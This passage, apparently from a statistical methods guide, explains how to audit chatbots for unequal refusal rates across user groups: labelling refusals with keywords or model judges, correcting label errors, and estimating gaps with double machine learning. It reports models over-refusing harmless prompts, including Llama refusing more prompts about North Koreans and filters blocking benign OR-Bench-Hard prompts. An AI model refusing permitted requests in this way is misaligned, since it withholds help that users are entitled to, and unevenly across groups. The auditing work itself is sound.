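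Kireyev has released his refusal labels, moderation scores and embeddings for 354,127 conversations, with keys that link them to the original logs. An auditor could match the WildChat conversations to users' countries and compare refusals by country. But all the conversations are in English, and many come from a sample that deliberately over-represents risky prompts. That sample is suitable for comparing similar requests, but not for estimating the raw gap in refusal rates.

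### Recognising a refusal

A log has no labels marking which replies are refusals. The simplest way to find them is to search for typical phrases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with words such as "sorry", "i cannot" or "it is not ethical". Such rules are easy to apply and reproduce, but they flag some replies that are not refusals and miss some that are. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a medical question that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and then offers advice. *FalseReject* (2025) argues that keywords also miss subtler refusals.

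Many researchers now use model judges instead of keywords to label refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a judge worked better than keywords. The study asked Llama 3.1 for two verdicts on each reply and counted the reply as a refusal if either was "yes". *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes an option between the two, a small classifier trained to detect refusals, which may need further training on replies from the chatbot being studied.

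A judge can also refuse, which is why *Think Before Refusal* (2025) prefers keywords followed by human review. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat to classify unsafe messages, it declined nearly every time. OpenAI's content filter also rejected some of Kireyev's requests to his judge, so he used WildGuard, an open classifier, for those conversations. This is a reasonable solution, but a different labeller then handles some of the most sensitive conversations. If B's users send more of them, the labels for the two groups will contain different errors.

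Kireyev's two labellers agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled, but their disagreements were very unevenly spread. In one sample of GPT-4o-mini's conversations, his main labels marked 978 refusals, and WildGuard classed 82% of those it could check as compliance. Kireyev suspects that GPT-4o-mini often refuses softly.

Soft refusals are hard even for people to identify. Hicke and Tomlinson had two annotators judge whether the chatbot had completed the user's main task, and the annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations. A low completion rate is also a poor measure of soft refusals, because in many "incomplete" conversations the user had no real task and had just written "Hi".

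It helps to label responses with more than two categories. *FalseReject* distinguishes direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. An auditor can also record evasions and requests for clarification separately, as the study of dialect and stated identity does, and report the gap between groups with and without them.

An auditor may also want to exclude refusals that reflect a missing capability. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found explicit refusals in 138 of 450 selected WildChat conversations, some of them because the model had no internet access. However, the stated reason for a refusal is not always the real one. One model declined to collect data from a website, calling it unethical, when it had no way to access the site. Refusal rates ranged from 27% of conversations with GPT-4 to 36% of those with GPT-3.5.

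Some refusals leave no text to classify because a separate filter blocks the exchange. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model wrote a refusal to another 6.2%, so the filter accounted for almost three quarters of all refusals. An auditor of the whole product should count these blocks, which a log of only completed exchanges would miss.

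### A gap that bias scores missed

Kashif and colleagues found a gap between prompts about North Koreans and prompts about Americans, which shows how much these choices matter. The groups are the people the prompts are about, not the users, but the labelling problems are the same.

Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral together gave 360 responses to each of two sets of prompts. The first set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone with a past or present mental illness. The second asked what should be done for such people, for example about housing assistance. Every confirmed refusal came from Llama. In the first set, it refused North Korean prompts 2.15 times as often as American ones (95% interval 1.52 to 3.31). In the second, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07).

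The rule for labelling refusals flagged replies that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", as well as very short replies. At first it matched only straight apostrophes, so it missed 20 refusals in which Llama wrote "can't" with a curly one, all in response to North Korean prompts. Without them, the count for North Koreans fell from 58 to 38 and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15, which would have hidden most of the gap. In the first set, the rule also wrongly flagged four substantive answers about North Koreans that contained one of the phrases partway through.

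The definition of refusal mattered just as much. In the first set, 28 responses about Americans and 8 about North Koreans opened with a disclaimer that the model was only an AI and then answered the question. The three models together refused 43 of 180 North Korean prompts and 20 of 180 American ones. Counting the disclaimers as refusals would raise the totals to 51 and 48, and the gap would almost disappear.

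Researchers who study bias in what models write often discard refusals before they score the text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* did so to avoid distorting its results. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and tested seven instruments for measuring bias: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four model judges. None detected the gap. One word list, Bias-Lexicon, gave refusals such low bias scores that including them lowered its measure of the disparity between North Koreans and Americans from 2.16 to 1.95. The other, HurtLex, showed a larger disparity, but only because it lists the word "can", which appears in "I can't". The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals. Two of the judges flagged most responses of any kind, and the other two rated most refusals as unbiased.

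A better judge would probably not solve this problem, because each instrument scores one response at a time. Bias in polite refusals lies in how often each group receives them, which cannot be seen in a single response. An audit therefore has to keep refusal as an outcome and compare its rate between groups.

The evidence about the models is weaker. Only one small model refused any requests, and Llama may have been reacting to sanctions against North Korea rather than to the nationality of the person described.

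### Errors in the refusal labels

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a refusal label. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the labeller catches, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. If the true refusal rate is p, the measured rate is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of requests from both group A and group B, and the labeller catches 95% of refusals in each. The labeller's specificity is 99% for A but 97% for B, perhaps because B's users ask more about their health and the labeller mistakes replies such as "I'm sorry to hear you are unwell" for refusals. The measured refusal rate is 9.5 + 0.9 = 10.4% for A and 9.5 + 2.7 = 12.2% for B. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 1.8 percentage points, although the true refusal rates are equal.

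Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most replies are not refusals. The 2-point difference in specificity applies to 90% of the replies and creates a gap of 1.8 points. A 2-point difference in sensitivity would apply to the other 10% and create a gap of 0.2 points. Counting a refusal when either of two verdicts is "yes" catches more refusals but also produces more false ones, so at low refusal rates it can add more error than it removes. Where refusals are common, sensitivity matters too. In the second set of prompts used by Kashif and colleagues, the faulty apostrophe rule caught all 33 confirmed refusals for Americans but only 66% of those for North Koreans.

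Errors that are equally common in both groups do not create a gap, but they make a real one look smaller. With 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity in both groups, a true gap of 2.6 points would appear as 2.4. An auditor should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group, especially when the groups write in different languages. Kireyev says that extending his method beyond English would require a judge validated in the new language.

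### Errors in the group labels

If a log does not record the user's group, the auditor has to infer it, for instance by guessing gender from a name or origin from a dialect. A wrong guess about gender does not matter in a study of how the chatbot reacts to names, but it is an error in a study of how often the chatbot refuses women.

Suppose the auditor wants to compare actual members of A and B. Of the users labelled B, 90% really belong to B, and so do 15% of those labelled A. For simplicity, each user sends one request. In the invented case of worse treatment, the true refusal rates are 4.8% for A and 13.0% for B. The measured rates are

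labelled B: 0.90 × 13.0 + 0.10 × 4.8 = 12.2%

labelled A: 0.15 × 13.0 + 0.85 × 4.8 = 6.0%.

The gap shrinks from 8.2 to 6.15 points, or 75% of its true size, because 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. An auditor who knows the 90% and 15% figures can recover the true gap by dividing 6.15 by 0.75.

Adjusting for content makes the problem worse. If the labeller is equally accurate for sensitive and benign requests, a sensitive request labelled A has a 35% chance of coming from B, because group B sends three quarters of the sensitive requests. The 4-point treatment effect for sensitive requests then appears as 2.5 points, and the 2-point effect for benign ones as 1.5. The average effect on B's requests is estimated at about 1.8 points instead of 2.6, or 69% of its true size, so dividing by 0.75 would not fully correct it.

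These calculations assume that labelling errors are unrelated to refusal, that is, that the chatbot refuses B's users who are mislabelled as A just as often as the rest of B's users. This assumption can easily fail when the labeller and the chatbot respond to the same signal. Suppose both recognise B's users by their dialect. With 10,000 requests from each group and the percentages above, the labeller mislabels 1,600 of B's requests as A's. If the chatbot fails to recognise the same 1,600, it treats them like A's requests and refuses 10.4% of them, compared with 13.5% of the other 8,400. The measured gap is then 7.0 points, and dividing by 0.75 gives 9.3, which is more than a point too high.

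### Correcting the labels with a checked sample

An auditor can correct the refusal labels by having people label a random sample from each group. The sample has to include replies the judge did not flag. Kashif and colleagues checked by hand the replies their rule had flagged, which reveals false alarms. They only searched the other replies for further refusal phrases, so they could not estimate how many refusals they had missed. The annotators should not know the user's group, although the text will sometimes reveal it.

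In the example of the false 1.8-point gap, human labellers would find that the judge overstates the refusal rate by an average of 0.4 points for A and 2.2 points for B. Subtracting these errors from the judge's rates of 10.4% and 12.2% gives 10% for both groups. With 10,000 replies per group, 1,000 of them checked by hand, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 0.8 points. With the hand labels alone, it would be 1.3 points, so the judge's labels still add information. But a standard error of 0.8 points is too large to detect a small effect, and even 4,000 hand labels per group would reduce it only to about 0.5.

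The same idea works for individual requests, which an auditor needs for a regression. Let J be the judge's label and H the human label, each 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if a person checked the reply and 0 if not, and let π be the probability of checking it. The corrected outcome is

J + (S / π) × (H − J).

For an unchecked reply, this is the judge's label. If π is 0.1 and a person overrules the judge's "refusal", the value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9, because that reply represents ten like it. The individual values look strange, but their average is correct however poor the judge is, as long as the auditor sampled replies at random with known probabilities and the human labels are right. Those probabilities can differ between replies, and it makes sense to check a larger share of the replies that the judge labelled as refusals or labelled with low confidence, since refusals are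 rare and a simple random sample contains few of them.

Group labels are harder to check because annotators often cannot tell a user's group from the text. The auditor has to ask a sample of users which group they belong to, or obtain reliable account data for them. These data show what share of each labelled group really belongs to B, and whether the chatbot refuses mislabelled members of B as often as correctly labelled ones. People who answer the survey may differ from those who ignore it, so the shares may not hold for all users.

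*Debiasing ML- or AI-Generated Regressors in Partially Linear Models* addresses the case where the regression an auditor would use to adjust for content includes a machine-predicted variable, such as an inferred group. It proposes estimators that converge on the true coefficient as the data grow, despite the prediction errors. These estimators outperformed other methods in simulations and on real data.

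## Estimating the gap with a partially linear model

The partially linear model extends the comparison of similar requests to real logs, where hardly any two requests are alike. No published study appears to have used it to compare refusals across user groups, so the evidence on how well it works comes from economics and simulations.

### The model and its assumptions

The model has two equations:

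Y = θD + g(X) + ε

D = m(X) + V.

Y is 1 if the chatbot refused the request and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the request came from group B and 0 if it came from group A. X is the set of controls, mainly request content. The model is partially linear because D enters linearly, multiplied by the group coefficient θ, while the controls enter through a function g that can have any shape. The function m(X) is the group propensity, the probability that a request with these controls came from group B. The error terms ε and V are the parts of Y and D that the rest of each equation leaves unexplained.

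The first equation assumes that the group signal raises the chance of a refusal by the same number of percentage points for every kind of request. This is false in the invented log, where the signal adds 2 points for benign requests and 4 for sensitive ones. The equation also assumes that ε averages zero in both groups at every value of X, meaning that once we know X, nothing else that influences refusals differs between the groups. This second assumption plays the same role as subset ignorability did for the prosecutor, and more computation can't replace it.

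The second equation assumes almost nothing, because m(X) is by definition the average of D among requests with the same controls. Confounding appears as variation in m(X). If m(X) were 0.5 for every request, both groups would send the same mix of requests and there would be nothing to adjust for. If m(X) is 0 or 1 for some kind of request, only one group sends it, and those requests contribute nothing to the estimate. The model therefore needs overlap, meaning that at least part of the log must consist of kinds of requests that both groups send.

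Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, use a weaker version in which ε only has to average zero at each value of X and be uncorrelated with D. θ is then the coefficient of the best-fitting model of this form, even if the true effect varies between requests. The estimate for the invented log is therefore still meaningful as a kind of average of the 2 and the 4.

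### Robinson's residual regression

We can estimate θ without knowing g. Average the first equation over all requests with the same X, whichever group sent them. The ε disappears, D becomes m(X), and the result is

ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X),

where ℓ(X) is the overall refusal rate for requests of that kind. Subtracting this from the first equation removes g:

Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − m(X)) + ε.

The left side is the refusal residual, which is how much more or less the chatbot refused than it usually does for such requests. D − m(X) is the group residual. A regression of one on the other gives

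θ = Σ(D − m(X))(Y − ℓ(X)) / Σ(D − m(X))²,

with both sums running over all requests.

Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, proposed inserting flexible estimates of the unknown functions into a formula of this kind. These estimates improve slowly as the data grow, but he showed that the error in the estimate of θ still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, as in an ordinary regression. An analyst who instead assumes the wrong shape for g will generally get the wrong θ, however large the sample.

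In the invented log, 7,000 of the 16,000 benign requests came from B, so the group propensity is 0.4375. The chatbot refused 460 of the 16,000, or 2.875%. Of the 4,000 sensitive requests, 3,000 came from B, so the group propensity is 0.75. The chatbot refused 1,320 of the 4,000, or 33%.

| Requests | Number | Group residual | Average refusal residual | Sum of products | Sum of squared group residuals |
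|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, benign | 9,000 | −0.4375 | −0.00875 | 34.45 | 1,722.7 |
| B, benign | 7,000 | 0.5625 | 0.01125 | 44.30 | 2,214.8 |
| A, sensitive | 1,000 | −0.75 | −0.03 | 22.50 | 562.5 |
| B, sensitive | 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 7.50 | 187.5 |
| Total | 20,000 | | | 108.75 | 4,687.5 |

Dividing 108.75 by 4,687.5 gives 0.0232, so θ is 2.32 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of 8.2 points. θ is slightly below the 2.6 points by which the chatbot disadvantages B's actual requests, because the regression gives more weight to the kinds of request that both groups send in similar numbers.

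### Why predicting refusals well is not enough

In a real log, the auditor has to learn the functions from the data, usually with machine learning. One approach is to train a model to predict refusals from content, subtract its predictions from the outcomes, and regress the remainder on the group. Since D is 0 for group A, this regression reduces to the average of Y − g(X) over group B's requests. This gives the right answer with the true g, but may not with a learned one.

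Machine learning does not give us the true g. With many controls, a learner has to use regularisation, which pulls its predictions towards a simpler pattern to avoid fitting noise. In the invented log, g is 1.9% for benign requests and 31.3% for sensitive ones, with an average of 7.7%. Suppose regularisation moves both predictions a fifth of the way towards that average, to 3.0% and 26.6%. The learner now predicts too few refusals of sensitive requests, which B sends more often. The average left over for B's requests therefore rises from 2.3 to 2.9 points, and the auditor wrongly attributes to the group 0.6 points that come from the content of the requests.

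A bigger log doesn't solve this. The standard error falls in proportion to 1/√N, but the error from regularisation usually falls more slowly, so the bias eventually exceeds the standard error. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, simulated the problem with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The true g was a smooth function of a few variables, which should have been an easy case, but the estimates of θ were still centred far from the true value.

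DiTraglia and Liu (2025), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, derive the exact bias of ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients on the controls towards zero. The bias disappears if the controls are unrelated to the group or have no effect on the outcome. Neither case involves confounding, so the method is biased in exactly those logs that need adjustment.

### Selecting controls that predict refusal or group

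One solution is to select the controls twice. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, use the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a short list of variables. They run one lasso to find controls that predict the treatment, here the group, and another to find controls that predict the outcome, here refusal. They then estimate the effect with an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment and every control on either list.

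The list for refusals can miss a confounder. Suppose that 60% of B's requests and 10% of A's mention a medicine, and that a mention raises the chance of a refusal by 1 point for everyone. Leaving this variable out would add about half a point to θ. But with 20,000 requests and a refusal rate like that in the invented log, its coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, which puts the effect only about two standard errors from zero. With 500 candidate controls, the penalty that Belloni and colleagues recommend keeps a variable only if it is roughly four standard errors from zero. A lasso for refusals would therefore usually drop the variable, while a lasso for the group would keep it because mentions of medicine are six times as common among B's requests.

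In simulations with 200 controls and 100 observations, selecting controls on the outcome alone could produce ten times as much bias as double selection. Belloni and colleagues also re-examined a well-known claim that legal abortion reduced crime in the United States. They had 576 state-year observations and 251 candidate controls, including squares and interactions of the original variables. Double selection kept between eight and fourteen controls, depending on the type of crime. The most important was a state's initial abortion rate. Including it made the estimated effect too imprecise to support the original conclusion.

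The method assumes sparsity, meaning that a fairly small number of controls is enough. This assumption is reasonable for hand-coded features such as "mentions a medicine", but harder to defend for embeddings, which spread the meaning of a text over hundreds of numbers.

### An equation that tolerates small errors

Robinson's formula is a more general fix because small errors in its two predictions largely cancel out. Suppose the auditor knows the group propensities exactly, but the refusal predictions have the same one-fifth shrinkage as before. Among benign requests, the group residuals sum to zero because 7,000 × 0.5625 = 9,000 × 0.4375. Adding the same error to every refusal prediction for these requests therefore doesn't change the sum of products. The same is true of sensitive requests, so θ stays at exactly 2.32.

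If the learner also shrinks the group propensities by a fifth, to 0.45 and 0.70, θ rises to 2.57, a bias of 0.25 points compared with 0.59 for the simpler method. If both predictions improve so that the shrinkage is only a tenth, the bias falls by about three quarters, to 0.06 points, while the simpler method's bias only halves, to 0.29. The partially linear model's bias falls faster because it depends on the product of the two prediction errors.

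Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality, after Jerzy Neyman. Formally, if we nudge the predicted functions slightly away from the true ones, the average of

(Y − ℓ(X) − θ(D − m(X))) × (D − m(X))

does not change to first order. The equation behind the simpler method multiplies by D instead of D − m(X), so any error in g that is related to the group passes straight into θ.

Orthogonality does not make the predictions irrelevant. Chernozhukov and colleagues require that, as the log grows,

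(error in m) × (error in m + error in ℓ)

shrinks faster than 1/√N. Each error here is the root mean square difference between the predicted and the true probabilities. If the log becomes four times as large, the standard error halves, so this product has to more than halve. It is sufficient for both errors to shrink faster than N to the power −1/4, which is much slower than an ordinary regression coefficient converges.

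The error in m appears twice because it also inflates the sum of squared group residuals, which pulls the estimate of θ towards zero. An auditor who knows the exact propensities, as in an experiment that assigns user identities at random, can tolerate poor refusal predictions. Perfect refusal predictions do not protect against a poor model of the group in the same way.

In the invented log, if each prediction is typically wrong by 1.5 percentage points, the bias in θ can be at most about 0.1 points. If each is typically wrong by 5 points, the bias could be as much as 1.1 points, nearly half the effect.

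The number of controls also matters. When g and m are linear, DiTraglia and Liu show that their version of the simpler method needs the number of controls to be small compared with √N, while the residual regression needs it to be small compared with N to the power ¾. For 20,000 requests, these figures are about 140 and 1,700. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, like the one Kireyev used, is clearly too large for the simpler method and not comfortably small for the residual regression, although neither figure is a cut-off.

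### Cross-fitting

A flexible learner can also fit the individual outcomes in its training data. In the extreme case, it memorises which requests the chatbot refused. Every refusal residual is then zero, and so is the estimate of θ, regardless of the true value. Milder overfitting distorts the estimate in ways that are harder to notice.

Cross-fitting prevents this by making each prediction with a model trained on other parts of the data. Training the models on one half of the log and estimating θ on the other would also work, but each step would use only half the data. In cross-fitting the parts swap roles, so every request helps to estimate θ. Chernozhukov and colleagues gave the name double machine learning to the combination of an orthogonal equation and cross-fitting. It is "double" because it predicts both the outcome and the treatment.

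A simulation by Ahrens and colleagues shows that cross-fitting and orthogonality are both useful. It used data modelled on 9,915 real households to test a related estimator of the average effect of eligibility for an American retirement savings plan on household wealth. The true effect was about $6,889. With both cross-fitting and orthogonality, the average estimate was off by $47, and 94.5% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. Without cross-fitting, the bias rose to $142 and coverage fell to 91.1%. With cross-fitting but without orthogonal equations, the biases were $595 and $756 and coverage was about 84%, even though those intervals used the true spread of the estimates, which a researcher would not know.

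For a log of refusals, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the users at random into five or ten parts, called folds, keeping all of a user's requests in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside. On the others, train one model to predict refusal from the controls and a separate model to predict the group from the controls. The refusal model must not include the group.
3. Apply both models to the fold set aside, and subtract the predictions from the actual refusals and groups to get the residuals.
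4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
5. Pool the residuals from all the folds and calculate θ with Robinson's formula.
6. Calculate a standard error clustered by user.
7. Repeat everything with new random folds and report the median.

Any tuning of the learners belongs inside step 2, as does adapting an embedding model to the task. Otherwise, information from the held-out fold leaks into the predictions for that fold. In one of their examples, Ahrens and colleagues adapted the embedding model separately for each set of training folds.

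Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two, because each model then has more training data. Ahrens and colleagues suggest using more folds for very small samples. Chernozhukov and colleagues also prefer pooling the residuals, as in step 5, to estimating θ separately in each fold and averaging the results.

### The standard error

If the predictions are good enough, the auditor can calculate the standard error as though ℓ and m were known. In the invented log, the leftover variation in refusals is about 0.066 per request. Dividing this by the sum of squared group residuals, 4,687.5, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0038, or 0.38 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 3.1 points.

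That calculation assumes that refusal is equally unpredictable for every request. This is false for a yes-or-no outcome, which varies much more when the chance of refusal is 30% than when it is 2%. The usual formula in double machine learning allows for unequal variance and gives a standard error of 0.36, which hardly changes the interval.

The assumption that requests are independent matters much more, because one user's requests tend to resemble one another. To cluster by user, we multiply each request's group residual by its leftover ε, add up these products for each user, and square each user's total. We then add up the squares, take the square root, and divide by the sum of squared group residuals to get the standard error. The formula needs a large number of users, even if each one sends many requests.

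Suppose each user in the invented log sent ten requests, and the products for any two requests from the same user had a correlation of 0.1. The standard error would rise from 0.38 to about 0.52 points, and the interval would widen to 1.3–3.3 points. If the standard error instead increased 6.55-fold, as Kireyev found for GPT-3.5, it would be about 2.5 points, and the auditor could not distinguish the effect from zero.

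DiTraglia and Liu object to treating the predictions as known, because the predictions can be quite uncertain when there are many controls relative to the sample size. Their Bayesian alternative averages over that uncertainty. In their simulations, it had smaller errors than the existing methods, and its intervals contained the true value at closer to the stated rate. The methods behave the same in large samples, so the choice matters most for small logs. DiTraglia and Liu work out the method for linear functions of the controls and say it extends easily to others.

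### Percentage points or odds

Since Y is 0 or 1, some analysts prefer a logistic model, in which group membership multiplies the odds of a refusal instead of adding percentage points. It keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, whereas the partially linear model can predict a negative chance of refusal for very safe requests if θ is negative.

Neither scale is right in general. In the invented log, the refusal rate rises from 30% to 34% for sensitive requests and from 2% to 4% for benign ones. The effect is larger for sensitive requests in percentage points, but larger for benign ones on the odds scale, because the odds double for benign requests and rise by only 20% for sensitive ones. A single coefficient is therefore a simplification on either scale.

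Percentage points suit an audit better than odds ratios because they translate directly into extra refusals. A gap of 2.32 points means about 23 extra refusals per 1,000 requests. Adding a control that predicts refusals can change the odds ratio for the group even when that control is perfectly balanced between the groups, so a change after adjustment doesn't necessarily indicate confounding. Robinson's subtraction also fails for the logistic model because averaging over the groups no longer separates θ from g, so a logistic version needs a different orthogonal equation.

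An auditor can still predict ℓ and m with logistic regression or any other classifier that supplies probabilities. Class labels alone are not enough. A model that labels every request in the invented log "not refused" is right 91% of the time but useless for adjustment. Many practitioners train classifiers for rare outcomes on an artificially balanced sample, which inflates the predicted probabilities, so the auditor has to correct them before calculating residuals. If the outcome is the corrected refusal label from a hand-checked sample, it can take values such as −9, and the auditor needs a model that predicts numbers rather than classes.

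### Choosing learners and spotting bad predictions

The choice of learner can determine the result in practice, although in theory any learner that predicts well enough will do. Ahrens and colleagues found this when they re-analysed a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated how much faster a task finds workers if it pays more, with controls that included the text of the task description. They tried twelve learners on 258,352 tasks and got estimates from −3.9 to 2.1.

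Estimates from models with poor cross-fitted predictions are unreliable. R² is the share of variation that a model predicts in data it was not trained on, from 1 for perfect predictions down to 0 or below for useless ones. Three versions of XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors, had an R² of about 0.86 for the outcome and 0.74 for the pay. Their estimates lay between −0.04 and −0.06, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. Three neural networks had an R² below 0.04 for the outcome and at most 0.22 for the pay. They produced both of the extreme estimates, with standard errors of around 3.

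The invented log shows what to expect when the outcome is a refusal:

| Predictions | R² for refusal | R² for group | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.18 | 0.06 | 2.32 |
| Same refusal rate for every request | 0 | 0.06 | 2.32 |
| Same group propensity for every request | 0.18 | 0 | 2.18 |
| Same refusal rate and same propensity | 0 | 0 | 8.20 |
| Both shrunk by a fifth | 0.17 | 0.06 | 2.57 |

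Even a model that gives the true probabilities has a low R², because the kind of request doesn't determine whether the chatbot refuses it or who sent it. An auditor should therefore compare R² across learners rather than look for a particular value. If the models predict neither refusals nor senders, the procedure returns the raw gap of 8.2 points, and an auditor who doesn't check R² will report it as an adjusted effect.

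The last row is more worrying, because a bias of 0.25 points comes with almost no loss of R². A calibration check would find the problem. The shrunken models predict that the chatbot refuses 28% of sensitive requests and that 70% of those requests come from B, while the true figures are 33% and 75%. Regressing the actual outcomes on the predicted ones should give a slope of 1, but here it would give 1.25. Ahrens and colleagues describe a recent proposal to recalibrate the predictions this way before estimating the effect. The auditor should run the check separately for different subjects, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out across the whole log.

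A very high R² for the group is also a warning sign. In a log of this size, an R² of 0.9 would leave so little variation in the group that the standard error would be about 1.2 points instead of 0.38. R² can be this high when the groups rarely ask for the same things or when the controls contain wording that reveals the group.

Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying a varied set of learners, including linear or logistic regression, regularised regression, trees and neural networks. The learner that best predicts refusals may not be the one that best predicts the group, so the auditor should choose each separately. For embeddings, Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, prefers ridge regression or shallow neural networks to the lasso, because the lasso selects individual numbers and those in an embedding have no fixed meaning.

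The auditor can also combine the learners by stacking, which takes a weighted average of their predictions, with weights chosen to minimise the error on data outside the training folds. In the Mechanical Turk example, stacking put nearly all the weight on the three XGBoost models and gave an estimate of −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020. Using only the best learner for each prediction gave −0.060. Such close estimates are reassuring about the learners, but they would be just as close if all the learners lacked the same confounder.

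Dividing the data into folds at random adds some noise to the estimate. In another example from Ahrens and colleagues, on the cost of going into hospital, one comparison had only 176 treated and 228 untreated observations. Five random divisions gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. Ahrens and colleagues follow Chernozhukov and colleagues in reporting the median estimate. For the standard error, they square each division's standard error, add the squared distance between that division's estimate and the median estimate, and take the square root of the median of these sums. If five divisions of the invented log gave 2.20, 2.28, 2.32, 2.41 and 2.50, each with a standard error of 0.38, the auditor would report 2.32 with a standard error of 0.39.

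If the estimates differ widely between divisions, the groups may barely overlap, a learner may be unstable, or the log may be too small for the method. Ahrens and colleagues therefore advise researchers to share the estimates from every division and to report which learners they tried, how they tuned them and how well each one predicted.

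## When the effect differs across requests or there are several groups

In the invented log, a B signal raises the refusal rate by 2 points for benign requests and 4 points for sensitive ones, but the partially linear model gives a single θ of 2.32. An auditor who publishes that number needs to know how it averages the two effects, because other averages can differ from it in size and even in sign.

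### How θ weights the requests

Let τ(X) be the effect of the signal on requests with controls X, and consider all the requests with one value of X. A share m of them come from B. Compared with the overall refusal rate for such requests, the chatbot refuses B's by (1 − m)τ more and A's by mτ less. The group residuals are 1 − m for B and −m for A, so the product of the two residuals averages

m × (1 − m)²τ + (1 − m) × m²τ = m(1 − m)τ.

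The squared group residuals average m(1 − m). Robinson's formula therefore gives

θ = Σ m(X)(1 − m(X)) τ(X) / Σ m(X)(1 − m(X)),

with both sums running over all requests. A request's weight is highest, at 0.25, when both groups send that kind of request equally often. It falls to 0.09 if 90% of such requests come from one group and to about 0.01 if 99% do. In the invented log, each benign request has a weight of 0.246 and each sensitive one 0.1875. Because there are four times as many benign requests, they receive 84% of the total weight, and 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 4 = 2.32.

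Joshua Angrist derived these weights for ordinary regressions in 1998. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2024) extends the result to the partially linear model and shows that no other weights give a more precise estimate if the outcome is equally unpredictable for every observation. Because the weights are never negative, θ can't be negative if the signal raises refusals for every kind of request.

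### When the effects offset each other

That guarantee fails when the signal raises the refusal rate for some requests and lowers it for others. Suppose the chatbot treats A's users as before, refusing 2% of benign and 30% of sensitive requests, but refuses 0% of B's benign requests and 40% of B's sensitive ones. The effects are −2 and +10 points, so θ is 0.84 × (−2) + 0.16 × 10 = −0.08 points. With a standard error of about 0.3 points, an auditor would find no sign of disparate treatment.

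B's users nevertheless receive 1,200 refusals, compared with the 1,040 they would receive if the chatbot treated them like A's users. They get 140 more answers to benign requests but 300 fewer to sensitive ones, which raises their refusal rate by 1.6 percentage points. θ does not reflect this increase because it gives sensitive requests a weight of 16%, although they make up 30% of the requests from B's users.

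| Average over | Weight on sensitive requests | Effects of 2 and 4 | Standard error | Effects of −2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ's weights | 16% | 2.32 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| All requests | 20% | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B's requests | 30% | 2.60 | 0.54 | 1.60 |
| A's requests | 10% | 2.20 | 0.30 | −0.80 |

The standard errors are for the case in the third column. The average over A's requests is more precise than θ because the chatbot's refusals are much more predictable for benign requests than for sensitive ones, which violates the condition for θ to be the most precise.

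θ also depends on how many requests each group sends. Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, shows that a regression coefficient of this kind is a mixture of the average effects on the two groups' own cases, and that the smaller group's effect gets more weight. In the invented log, the mixture is 30% of the effect on B's requests and 70% of the effect on A's. If B sent only 500 requests in the same proportions, the share for B's effect would rise to 90%. In the offsetting case, θ would then be 1.35 instead of −0.08, although the chatbot treats everyone exactly as before. Two auditors who studied the same chatbot on sites with different numbers of B users could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

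Słoczyński gives an example from a job training programme, using data in which only 1.1% of people had taken part. A simple regression put the effect of training on earnings at $794. A more flexible regression put it at $796 for participants but −$4,930 averaged over everyone in the data. The simple estimate nearly matched the flexible one for participants, though both were about $1,000 below the $1,794 that the programme's original experiment found for them. His rule of thumb is that such a coefficient approximates the average effect on the treated group when that group is very small, and the average effect on everyone when the two groups are about the same size. The rule assumes that the propensities vary equally within both groups. That assumption fails in the invented log, where the groups are the same size but the mixture is 30:70.

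### Which average to report

The average over B's requests, 2.6 points in the original case, measures the extra refusals that B's users received. The average over all requests, 2.4 points, is Gaebler and colleagues' second-stage effect. The average over A's requests shows how A's refusal rate would change if the chatbot treated A's users like B's.

θ suits a narrower question, which is whether the signal makes a difference to the kinds of request that both groups send. It is a sensible starting point because it is often precise when the other averages are not. A θ clearly different from zero is evidence that the signal matters for at least some requests. A θ near zero does not show that the chatbot treats the groups alike, so an auditor should not clear a chatbot on the strength of θ alone.

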